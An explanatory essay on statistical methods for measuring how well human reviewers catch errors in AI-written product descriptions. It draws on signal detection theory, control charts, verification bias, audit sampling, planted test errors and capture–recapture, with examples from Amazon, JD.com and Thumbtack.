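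*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. With c for the catch rate and s for the sound-pass rate, they are

skill: d′ = z(c) − z(1 − s)

threshold: t = −½ [z(c) + z(1 − s)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher t means a more lenient reviewer. Reviewers who reject 20% of drafts without reading them have c and 1 − s both equal to 20%, so their d′ is zero.

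Amazon's reviewers caught about 40% of the faulty advertisements and wrongly rejected about 0.9% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a t of about 1.3. Liu and colleagues don't make this calculation. It suggests that the reviewers could tell good text from bad fairly well but needed strong evidence before they rejected anything. If their skill stayed the same, a different threshold would have changed the results considerably:

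| Threshold | Faulty ads caught | Sound ads wrongly rejected | Acceptance rate | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3, as measured | 40% | 1,214 | 97% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 60% | About 4,200 | 94% | 2.1% |
| 0, neutral | 86% | About 20,200 | 82% | 0.8% |

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. In simplified form, the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* is to reject a draft when its warning signs are at least β times as likely in a faulty draft as in a sound one, where

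β = (sound drafts ÷ faulty drafts) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a missed fault)

Amazon had about 19 sound advertisements for every faulty one. The reviewers' measured threshold corresponds to a β of about 17, which would be right if publishing a bad advertisement did only slightly more harm than discarding a good one. That weighting is strange, because the model can replace a discarded advertisement at almost no cost, while Liu and colleagues warn that "even a few low-quality ads could damage the brand's reputation". If publishing a bad advertisement does 19 times as much harm as discarding a good one, the neutral threshold is best, and the team should have been content with an acceptance rate of about 82%.

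The theory assumes that reviewers can see some evidence of every fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the ability to detect relevant cues as a precondition of successful monitoring. If nobody has looked up a product's battery capacity, reviewers have no cue that the figure in the copy is wrong. Stricter reviewers would stop more exaggeration, but they would catch wrong capacities only by rejecting drafts at random, so the 86% figure is probably too optimistic.

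Across the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the rarity of targets had a large effect on people's thresholds (1.8 standard deviations) but no reliable effect on their skill (0.13). The smaller studies reported larger shifts in threshold, so publication bias may have inflated the threshold figure.

An acceptance rate measures how often reviewers agree with the AI, but it can't separate their skill at spotting errors from their strictness. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of studies that evaluate AI-assisted decisions by accuracy or by agreement with the AI, because neither measure shows whether the AI has shifted people's decision thresholds.

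### What might help reviewers

The simplest aid is to put the product record beside the draft. The reviewer doesn't have to search for it and can more easily spot a wrong battery capacity, at least if the record is right. But the reviewer may still not use it. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment had a list of the correct answers and still stayed too close to the wrong score. The experiment had no group without the list, so it can't show how much the list helped.

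Another idea is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, half the physicians did this, and it didn't improve their results. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. A copy reviewer could read the product record before the draft, but this result gives little reason to expect that to help much.

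None of these experiments tested highlighting, in which software marks each factual claim in a draft for the reviewer to check. Highlighting should help with claims that are easy to skim past, such as "double-walled" in a cheerful sentence, but reviewers may treat unmarked text as safe. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found that people kept roughly their unaided threshold when an AI helped them weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. This modestly supports showing the matching line of the record, or "no match", next to each claim, without a green tick.

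The evidence for slower quotas is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, in which forcing them to respond more slowly made no difference. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which enforced delays reduced the shift towards leniency, but they found no reliable effect of time limits across the studies they combined. Some misses may be slips, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep giving the same answer can start to give it too quickly. An undo button might let reviewers correct a few of these slips.

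Extra time is more likely to help if reviewers use it to look things up. In one simulation that *For the record* covers, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note. A reviewer with 30 seconds per description can't do comparable work, and requiring them to wait another 30 seconds before clicking won't change that unless they open the product page.

Of the seven attempts, only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. It also raised false alarms, as expected if it made people stricter but not more skilful. A shop could imitate it with planted errors, and might accept the extra rejections when replacement drafts cost little. Constant feedback is less promising, because it strengthens the expectation that nothing is wrong. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who looked for rare fake IDs,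 advises against it. The study adds that a human screener would be unnecessary if the right answer to each case were already known.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a plain warning, which takes very little effort to give, reduced how much people absorbed an AI's bias. But Levari and colleagues' participants shifted their judgments despite a warning, so warnings may help stop reviewers from trusting the AI too much without keeping their standards steady.

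Adding a second reviewer may be the strongest remedy. If two people each catch 40% of faults independently, and the shop publishes only what both accept, it will catch 64%. They have to work separately, because having two people search together was another of the seven attempts that failed. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, separate double reading did at least as well as inserting test cases. For product copy, the shop will catch less than 64% if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. For example, two people who compare the kettle's description with the same incomplete record will probably both accept the double wall.

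## Watching the daily rate and checking rejected drafts

The daily acceptance rate costs almost nothing to track because the shop already has the counts, while second reviewers and slower quotas cost money. JD.com uses the rate to decide when staff should read rejected drafts, which works only if someone can tell a real change in the rate from random variation.

### How far chance moves the rate

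Even if a model and its reviewers never changed, the acceptance rate would differ a little from day to day, just as 100 coin tosses don't always give 50 heads. A control chart plots each day's rate between two limits that allow for this. For a proportion, the limits are

Ā ± 3√(Ā(1 − Ā) ÷ n)

where Ā is the average rate over a baseline period and n is the number of drafts reviewed that day. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. With an average of 80%, the limits depend heavily on n:

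| Drafts reviewed in a day | Three standard errors | Rates inside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 28,570 (JD.com's busiest day) | 0.7 points | 79.3% to 80.7% |
| 11,900 (JD.com's average day) | 1.1 points | 78.9% to 81.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 76.2% to 83.8% |
| 200 (a small category) | 8.5 points | 71.5% to 88.5% |

If JD.com's figures count drafts submitted for review, a 79% acceptance rate on its busiest day would be clear evidence of a change, but the same rate in a category with 200 drafts would be no evidence of one.

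Quality engineers call the ordinary variation of a stable process "common cause" and variation with a specific, findable reason "special cause". Mohammed (2008), in *Plotting basic control charts*, advises against drawing a control chart without a clear plan for investigating special causes. JD.com's published rule is only part of such a plan, because it doesn't define a low rate.

With limits at three standard errors, a chart of a stable process gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. A shop that charts 20 categories separately would get a tolerable one false alarm every two or three weeks. In small categories, missed changes are the bigger problem. If the true rate in the 200-draft category fell from 80% to 75%, the chart would signal on only about one day in seven. If the shop pooled a week's drafts, the chart would detect that fall more than 90% of the time.

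Slow changes are harder still to detect. A category whose acceptance rate falls by a tenth of a point a day is down three points after a month and still well inside its limits. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) warn in *The I′-chart* that charts of this type are relatively insensitive to small or gradual shifts, and that limits based on fewer than about 20 to 25 points are less reliable. One alternative is to plot a running average that gives older days less weight. Chen and Yang (2022) use this method in *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* because it is sensitive to small shifts.

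### Why real rates vary more than the formula allows

The formula assumes that every draft has the same chance of acceptance and that each decision is independent of the others. Neither assumption holds in a shop. The chance of acceptance varies because JD.com retrained its models daily, the products changed, and the reviewers on duty presumably changed too. Decisions are not independent because one bad supplier file can spoil hundreds of drafts at once. In the extreme case where reviewers always accepted or rejected drafts in whole batches of 100, the 28,570 drafts would carry only as much information as 286, and the limits would be 7.1 percentage points either side instead of 0.7.

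This problem, called overdispersion, is most visible when n is large. If the true rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one point, the limits in the 200-draft category should be 9.0 points either side instead of 8.5, a trivial difference. On JD.com's busiest day they should be 3.1 points instead of 0.7, so a manager using the simple formula would investigate many ordinary days.

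The quality engineer David Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, gives the plain explanation: "Some days it's hot and some days it's cold." His correction, the p′ ("p prime") chart, measures the extra variation instead of assuming that there is none. It takes three steps:

1. For each day, subtract the average rate from the day's rate and divide by that day's standard error. Call the result z.
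2. Take the size of the change in z from each day to the next, average these changes, and divide by 1.128, the average gap between two random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Call this σz.
3. Multiply the original limits' distance from the average by σz.

If the simple formula is correct, σz is about 1 and the limits stay about the same. The example in Laney's slides, *Improved Control Charts for Attributes* (2006), averages 12,429 items per point, about JD.com's daily average, and most of its points fall outside the uncorrected limits.

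JD.com hasn't published its daily rates, so this example uses hospital data. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* lists how many patients English emergency departments saw within four hours in each of 20 weeks. The average was 95.3%, with about 279,000 attendances a week. The simple formula puts the limits 0.12 percentage points either side of the average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, too many to believe that each had a special cause. Laney's steps give a σz of about 10.6, which widens the limits to 1.3 points either side, and all 20 weeks fall inside them.

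The wider limits make real falls harder to detect. With a σz of 10.6, JD.com's limits would be 7.5 points either side of the average, so a five-point fall would pass as normal. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* treats statistical correction as a last resort, only after looking for missing factors that explain the variation. That order seems better for a shop, which can first chart product categories and reviewers separately, then apply Laney's correction to whatever variation remains.

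### A fall with nothing wrong

Product mix is the first factor to check. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of drafts for phones and 60% for food supplements, which attract more health claims. With two phone drafts for every supplement draft, the overall rate is 80%. A large supplement brand then joins the shop, and the numbers of phone and supplement drafts become equal. The overall rate falls to 75%, a drop seven times the distance from the average to the simple limit on a busy day, even though neither the quality of the model's writing nor the reviewers' strictness has changed.

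A change in the product mix can also hide a real problem. If acceptance of supplement drafts fell from 60% to 45% while the mix shifted to seven phone drafts for every two supplement drafts, the overall rate would still be 80%.

The remedy is to calculate a second rate with the mix held fixed. Applying each period's category rates to the original two-to-one mix gives 80% in the first case, where nothing went wrong, and 75% in the second. The adjustment is worth making in real shops because categories differ. The "validness" scores that Guo and colleagues reported at JD.com ranged from 91% for women's clothing to 99% for home appliances, so a busy fortnight for dresses could lower the overall rate even if every category's rate stayed the same.

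### A steady rate with six times the errors

Changes in the model and in the reviewers can cancel out. Suppose a shop installs a new model that invents more product features but describes them more convincingly. More drafts are faulty and reviewers catch fewer of them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate (f) | 20% | 30% |
| Catch rate (c) | 90% | 60.8% |
| Sound-pass rate (s) | 97.5% | 97.5% |
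| Acceptance rate (A) | 80% | 80% |
| Published error rate (e) | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| Faulty texts published, per 28,570 drafts | About 570 | About 3,360 |

An exact match like this would be a coincidence, but the two effects are likely to partly cancel whenever the same cause makes faults both more common and harder to see.

Reviewers' mistakes make the chart less sensitive to changes in the fault rate, even when their catch rate stays the same. When the fault rate rises, the acceptance rate falls by only c + s − 1 times as much. With the figures calculated for Amazon's advertisements, that multiplier is about 0.4, so if the fault rate doubled from 4.9% to 9.8%, the acceptance rate would fall by about two percentage points.

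Factories have the same difficulty with human inspectors. In 1980, Kenneth Case, an industrial engineer, worked out how inspection errors affect this chart and proposed a version that compensates for them. Chen and Yang correct each day's rate with what amounts to the Rogan–Gladen formula. They report that in simulations their corrected chart detects changes about as fast as a chart with no inspection errors. That is hard to accept, because the correction only rescales the daily rate, and the limits have to be rescaled with it, so a point that was inside the limits before the correction should still be inside them afterwards.

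The correction also requires the reviewers' error rates, which Chen and Yang acknowledge are usually unknown, so they suggest trying several plausible values. In the example above, a shop that measured c at 90% last year and never again would calculate a fault rate of 20% both before and after the new model arrived.

### Why a rise needs explaining too

Some faults are too rare to noticeably change the acceptance rate. If reviewers on a busy day accept five dangerous texts they would normally have rejected, the rate rises by 0.02 points. It would take about 200 such decisions to reach even the simple limit, which is another reason to count dangerous faults separately.

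Those five acceptances would also raise the acceptance rate, which managers like. JD.com's rule applies only when the rate is low. Chen and Yang similarly set the lower limit for the reject rate at zero because they assume that a process going wrong produces more rejects. That assumption is reasonable when a dependable inspector checks a machine's output, but in human screening, fewer rejections can also mean that people have stopped reading the drafts.

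If the rate goes from 80% to 84%, the model may have improved, or the shop may have listed more phones, tightened its filter, removed a reason from the reviewers' form or hired more lenient reviewers. The shop can rule some of these out with records it probably has, which are the rate for each reviewer, the time spent on each draft, the number of drafts the filter removed and the mix of products. If these records don't point to another cause, the model is more likely to have improved, though reviewers may still be missing a new kind of fault.

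### How to read the rejected drafts

When the chart signals a fall, the rejected drafts are the obvious place to look. JD.com could have about 5,700 of them on a busy day. A workable check has five steps.

Rejected drafts should be sampled at random, since the drafts at the top of the pile may all come from one supplier. If the acceptance rate fell in only one category, the sample should come from that category. In a sample of 200, a cause behind 5% of rejections will appear about ten times, while a cause behind 1% has a 13% chance of not appearing at all.

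A second reader should judge each draft again without seeing the first reviewer's reason for rejecting it. Without this step, engineers could end up chasing problems that don't exist. Amazon found in a second check that 29% of rejections were mistakes. At that rate, a sample of 200 rejected drafts would contain 58 sound ones.

Rejection notes are more useful when reviewers record the specific error. A note such as "Describes a stovetop kettle, product is electric" is specific enough to search for, whereas "Not relevant" is too broad to act on.

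**Trace the fault to its source.** The same visible fault can have several origins:

| What the second reader finds | Source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The draft gives 1.7 litres, as the record does, but the photograph shows 1.5 | Product data | Correct the record and redo every text based on it |
| The record gives 1.7 litres and the draft 2.7 | Model | Change its instructions or training |
| The draft contains a banned phrase | Filter | Add the phrase and its variants |
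| Two careful readers disagree about "boils fast" | Guideline | Add examples on both sides of the line |

After fixing the problem, the shop should regenerate the failed drafts to check the fix. It should also regenerate some drafts that reviewers had accepted, because a new rule can damage good text.

Zhang and colleagues mention fixing only the model. If the product data caused the fault, retraining the model could make it rely less on correct records as well. Reading 50 rejected drafts every week, rather than only after a bad day, would reveal problems that never push the rate outside its limits. Checking a sample of the drafts the filter removes would show whether it discards sound ones before anyone sees them.

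### How Amazon repaired the "Stanley Cup" fault

The first round of Amazon's advertising project is a good example of tracing a fault. Reviewers rejected 15% of the material overall. They rejected about 10% of all the material as "not relevant", including the ice hockey text for "Stanley Cup".

Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the product lookup, which ran before the language model wrote the advertisement, so better writing instructions wouldn't have helped much. The lookup turned the search term and every product's text into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then chose the products whose numbers were closest to the search term's. For "Stanley Cup", the closest matches were hockey products, so the model wrote about the wrong goods.

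The team replaced this lookup with a list of the products that Amazon's search page shows for the term, which they refresh regularly because the page changes. For "Stanley Cup", these are the products a shopper sees after searching for the term or clicking the advertisement.

Liu and colleagues report that irrelevance fell from 10% to 1% and credit the new lookup with reducing overall rejections from 15% to 2.79%. The two overall rejection rates almost certainly count different things. The first-round table has a count of 3,067 search terms in its heading and an "accept but mixed" column, which makes sense only for a group of texts. The 2.79% is a share of 150,000 individual headlines and descriptions, 15 for each of 10,000 terms.

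The difference in units could have a large effect on the comparison. The second round had about 4,185 rejected texts. If they were spread at random, about 35% of search terms would have had at least one, close to the 34% of terms that were rejected or mixed in the first round. If instead each affected term had all 15 of its texts rejected, only 2.8% of terms would have been affected. The published figures don't show where between 2.8% and 35% the actual share falls.

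Other things changed between the rounds too:

- The first form included a reason for text that left out the search term, and the second didn't. "Too specific", which accounted for over a fifth of rejections in the second round, was not on the first form.
- The team rewrote the instructions to the model, asking for phrases such as "Buy Now" and for headlines that contained the search term.
- A model judge scored each headline's relevance, and the system replaced any that scored below 4 out of 5. About a quarter of the unfiltered texts scored below 4, so if the reviewers saw only the filtered set, much of the weak text had already gone.

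The fall in irrelevance is still believable. A wrong lookup tends to make every text for a search term irrelevant, so 10% of terms should correspond to roughly 10% of texts. In the second round, irrelevance accounted for 48.64% of the 2.79%, or about 1.4% of texts. The relevance filter may have caused some of that improvement. To separate its effect from that of the lookup, the team would have had to run both lookups on the same terms, with the same instructions, filter and form. Its online tests compared each version only with the old template advertisements.

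### Sending reviewers' comments back to the model

At Amazon, people had to work out what the rejections had in common. Thumbtack, an American marketplace for local services such as plumbing and photography, passes reviewers' objections directly to the model. *Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (Ravisankar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which writes preference tags, short labels that tradespeople use to choose the jobs they want. The system has been live since April 2026 and covers 132 occupations.

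Reviewers see the tags in a shared spreadsheet, where they mark each one "keep", "update" or "delete" and can edit its name or write a comment. The system copies unresolved comments into a file for that occupation, which the model reads before its next attempt. Of 4,112 tags, reviewers kept 3,253, updated 302 and deleted 557. The acceptance rate was 79% counting only "keep" and 86% counting "update" as well, but the comments are far more useful than either number. For example, reviewers objected to bare nouns such as "Appliances" because a repairer would find the tag either obvious or meaningless. The team then changed its automatic scoring to score such tags lower.

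Ravisankar and colleagues don't report whether later attempts drew fewer deletions, so it's unclear how much the comments helped. One rule they describe did damage by barring certain tags for any category with "and" or "or" in its name, on the assumption that the category combined separate services. For electricians, coverage dropped from ten categories out of ten to one, because names like "Circuit Breaker Panel or Fuse Box" describe a single service. Sending one reviewer's objection straight to the model could cause a similar overcorrection in product copy. If someone comments "don't mention walls" on the kettle draft, the next draft for a kettle that really is double-walled may leave out its best feature.

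No reviewer could have found the largest problem after launch by reading tags. In the first two weeks, the system made 9.3 million checks on whether a tradesperson suited a job, and 41% failed because the person's profile lacked the required tag. The tags existed, but nobody had added them to existing profiles.

### What rejected drafts can't reveal

A careful check of rejected drafts provides two useful numbers. One is how many faulty drafts the reviewers caught, which is f × c as a share of all drafts. The other is how many sound drafts they threw away, or (1 − f)(1 − s). If Amazon had checked only its rejections, it would have known this much:

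| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | ? | 2,971 |
| Sound | ? | 1,214 |
| Total | 145,815 | 4,185 |

The 2,971 faults mean that at least 2% of the drafts were faulty. They put no limit on how many faults reviewers accepted, so the catch rate and the published error rate could be almost anything. Checking all 4,185 rejections instead of a sample would make the right-hand column exact, but it wouldn't fill in any of the question marks.

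Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which is much more conclusive, only for men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. If researchers calculate the test's accuracy only from men who had biopsies, it appears to catch a larger share of cancers than it does, because the data leave out most of the cancers it misses.

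The mistake is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of coronary artery disease.

A shop makes the same mistake if it calculates its reviewers' catch rate from only the faults it knows about. Suppose customers' complaints had exposed 100 of the roughly 4,374 faulty advertisements that Amazon's reviewers accepted. The team would have known of 3,071 faulty advertisements, including the 2,971 its reviewers caught, and would have calculated a catch rate of 97% when the real rate was about 40%.

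In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for medical tests. It takes the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative results, and applies each share to everyone with that result. The correction therefore needs some verified negatives, so a shop using it would have to check some accepted texts. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the shares are unbiased only if the test result alone determines who gets verified. Buyer complaints don't meet this condition. Buyers complain more about copy that leads to burnt hands than about dull copy, so the texts they report are not a fair sample of the accepted ones.

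The correction is also unreliable when the check finds few missed cases, so checking only 200 accepted advertisements would leave Amazon's catch rate very uncertain.

Using a weaker check on the accepted texts also introduces bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had angiography, the more reliable test. The researchers classed the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared during follow-up. When patients with positive scans get the better test and those with negative scans get a lesser one, the scan can look more accurate than it is, both at detecting clots and at clearing patients who have none. A shop introduces the same bias if it has an expert reread the rejected kettle drafts but assumes the accepted ones are sound because nobody has complained.

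## Finding errors among accepted texts

To learn how many faulty texts its reviewers have accepted, a shop needs evidence other than the rejected texts. It can have someone reread a sample of accepted texts, test the reviewers with planted faults, compare two reviewers' decisions on the same texts, or wait for customers to complain.

Most of the examples below use one invented shop. In a week, its reviewers receive 11,000 drafts and accept 10,000, so the acceptance rate, A, is 91%. Of the accepted texts, 9,000 describe household goods and 1,000 describe food.

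### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, a computer picks some of the week's accepted texts at random. For each text, an auditor opens the product page, looks at the photographs and asks the supplier about anything doubtful. Auditors who know that a colleague has already accepted every text may be less suspicious, so the shop should mix in some rejected texts and hide the colleague's decisions.

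An audit can find no errors even when some of the accepted texts are faulty. If a share p of the accepted texts is faulty, a random sample of n texts has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing no faults. This is the simplest case of the formula for factory samples in *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. With p at 1% and n at 300, the chance is 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the shop could still have published nearly 100 faulty texts that week. For clean samples of other sizes, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of texts sampled.

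| Texts audited, all clean | Highest error rate still plausible | Work at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

The last row shows what it would take to rule out a rate above one false allergen claim in 10,000 texts. The check would require three weeks of this shop's entire output and more than 300 eight-hour shifts, and the shop might be using a different model by the time it was finished.

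The limits also assume that the auditor never misses a fault. An auditor who notices only 80% of faults could find none in 300 texts even if the true rate were as high as 1.25%.

### Checking risky categories more often

Most of the texts checked in a purely random audit could do little harm. If the shop audits 400 texts in proportion to its output, only 40 will describe food. It could instead audit 200 from each category. Suppose it then finds four faulty texts about household goods (2%) and 20 about food (10%).

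Adding these up gives 24 faults in 400 texts, or 6%, which is far too high because food makes up half of the sample but only a tenth of the output. To correct this, the shop multiplies each category's rate by its share of the accepted texts:

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 2.8%, or about 280 faulty texts

The even split makes the estimate for food much more precise, cutting its standard error from 4.7 percentage points to 2.1. It makes the overall estimate slightly less precise (0.9 points instead of 0.8), which seems worthwhile when the food texts are the dangerous ones. It also yields about twice as many faulty texts to learn from.

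The shop can weight its results back only if it knows how likely each text was to enter the sample. Liu and colleagues describe a sampler that could pick 1,000 search terms for human review from 20 million a day. One version favours advertisements for which the model is least confident in its automatic verdict. This helps find difficult cases, but it can miss false claims that the model accepts with confidence, such as a double wall that doesn't exist. A shop that uses this method should keep a separate random sample to estimate the error rate.

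### The elusion test

Lawyers in American lawsuits have a similar problem. Each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case but may hold millions, so its lawyers use search terms or software to find the likely ones and leave most of the rest unread. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the documents they planned to leave out and count the relevant ones. A shop can check its accepted texts the same way, since nobody plans to read those again either. The share of faulty texts in a random sample estimates the published error rate.

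The 2023 order in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, available on FindLaw, addresses how far to trust such a test. Deal Genius's lawyers sampled 2,397 of about 590,000 documents and found two relevant ones, or 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed one more search term, which produced 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over documents, estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained in the pile, which had grown to 662,502. But he thought the 28 documents missed by the sample cast doubt on the test, and warned that the 0.08% might be "misleading".

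That objection to the sample seems unfair. The sample had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28, and finding 28 is compatible with an estimate of 530. A better objection is that two relevant documents are too few for a precise estimate, since the true number could have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many rare documents there are, but a poor way to find them. If a shop's audit finds one kettle falsely described as "double-walled", somebody should search every accepted kettle description for the same phrase.

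Lawyers can also sample the wrong pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by Douglas Forrest for a professional body in electronic evidence, gives an invented case with five million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person marked it relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| A person marked it irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
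| Nobody read it | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Lawyers who sample only the unread documents, and trust their colleagues' verdicts on the rest, will calculate that they found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. If they also sample the documents their colleagues accepted and rejected, the estimate falls to 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%. Their colleagues had read and wrongly rejected most of the missing documents.

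Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who generally want the other side to search harder, but he also cites an actual case. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that an elusion test, which samples the documents the software discarded, had put one review's success at 100%. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier verdicts, and the figure fell to 64%. The elusion sample contained no relevant documents, but the reviewers had marked many relevant documents as irrelevant. According to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, the collection held 45,004 documents and the review team had 24 people. Courts in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices have rejected validation by elusion sample alone.

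A shop would make the same mistake if it audited only the descriptions that went live because a seller didn't respond, and assumed that those a person had accepted were sound. The audit should cover every route to publication.

### Passing or failing a whole batch

Factories have long used samples to decide what to do with a batch of goods, a practice called acceptance sampling. In NIST's example, inspectors check 52 items from a batch of 10,000. If they find three defects or fewer, the batch passes. Otherwise they check every item and replace the defective ones. A shop could treat the drafts from one supplier's file as a batch, and read all of them only if a sample contained too many errors.

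The average outgoing quality is the average share of defective items that leave the factory under such a plan, much like the published error rate. If 3% of the items in every batch are defective, 93% of batches pass and the outgoing share is 2.8%. The outgoing share peaks at 3.7% when 6% of items are defective. It falls as the incoming share rises further, because more batches fail and go through the full check. The average number of inspections per batch rises from 753 when 3% of items are defective to 8,854 when 12% are.

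These figures assume that inspectors never make mistakes. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors*, a 1974 dissertation, objected that this ignored "considerable evidence". Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) note in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* that the main international standard still relies on this assumption.

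Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, calculated what happens without it. When inspectors miss defects, the outgoing goods are worse at every level of incoming quality. When they wrongly reject good items, the outgoing goods improve, because more batches get a full check, but the work increases. Their inspectors missed 15% of defects. Amazon's reviewers, by the earlier calculation, missed about 60% of faulty advertisements, and putting their rates into the 52-item plan gives this:

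| Faulty share of each batch | Outgoing share, perfect inspectors | Outgoing share, reviewers like Amazon's |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| 12% | 1.4% | 10.4% |

Perfect inspectors would clean up nearly all of the worst batches, but with reviewers like Amazon's, two-thirds of those batches pass, and the full check leaves 60% of the faults in the rest. Actual results might be a little better, since the table keeps the catch rate fixed. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* cites many studies in which inspectors' error rates changed with the quality of the incoming goods, and reviewers might well become more alert in a batch where one draft in eight is faulty.

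Khan and Duffuaa advise companies to measure their inspectors' errors in a well-designed experiment and then choose a plan that allows for them.

### Planting errors in the queue

A shop can run that experiment during normal work. It takes sound drafts, puts one known fault in each, and slips them into the review queue. It counts how many the reviewers reject, then removes every planted draft before publication. The removal needs a reliable automatic block, because a false "dairy-free" claim on a product page is just as dangerous if the shop planted it.

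If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 81%. Rechecking a sample of rejected drafts then makes it possible to estimate how many faulty drafts the reviewers accepted. Suppose 140 of 200 rechecked drafts are faulty, which suggests about 700 faulty drafts among the week's 1,000 rejections. If those 700 are 75% of all the faulty drafts, there were about 933 in total and reviewers accepted about 233 of them. That estimate ranges from about 165 to 315 across the catch rate's confidence interval, ignoring uncertainty in the 700.

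Airports have used planted errors for decades. Their software, called threat image projection, adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

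Screeners who spotted more planted images also found more of the real items, so the method is useful for comparing screeners. But they found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who spots 90% of planted images should not be expected to spot 90% of actual threats. The hit rate on planted images also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year.

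Some planted images are easy because they look wrong. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Among images projected onto loose items in a tray, the figure was 65%, compared with 8% for bags. (The researchers had deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed, and weighted the ratings back to correct for it.)

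Planted faults in product text can look just as odd. If someone changes a kettle's capacity from 1.7 litres to 17, a reviewer will notice without opening the product record. Copying real faults from past audits is better, but an auditor had to notice those faults, so the subtlest kinds will be missing. If reviewers catch 75% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, the shop in the example published about 467 faulty texts that week, twice its estimate.

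The number of planted errors needed depends on whether the shop wants to measure its team or each reviewer. Two hundred are enough for a useful team figure. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per person to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with modest reliability. They needed 214 on average to reach the minimum reliability they recommend when results affect someone's job. Planted images appeared in 2.9% of the bags. At that rate, a copy reviewer who reads a draft every 30 seconds would see about 28 planted errors in an eight-hour shift and reach 100 in four shifts.

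The airport's system recorded only whether screeners noticed the planted items, so it couldn't measure how often they flagged harmless bags. A shop should also plant drafts it knows are sound. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two people can estimate how many errors a set of texts contains, without any planted errors, by reading the texts separately and each listing the errors they find. Suppose the first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Together they have found 50 different errors.

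The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the 30 faults on the second list are half of all the faults, there are 60:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

That leaves ten faults that neither reviewer found. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by about ten faults in either direction, although the total can't be below the 50 already found.

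The method assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. Maisano and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply inspectors' miss rates to get the chance that all of them miss a defect. Here the miss rates are one-third and one-half, so both reviewers would miss one-sixth of the errors, or ten of the 60.

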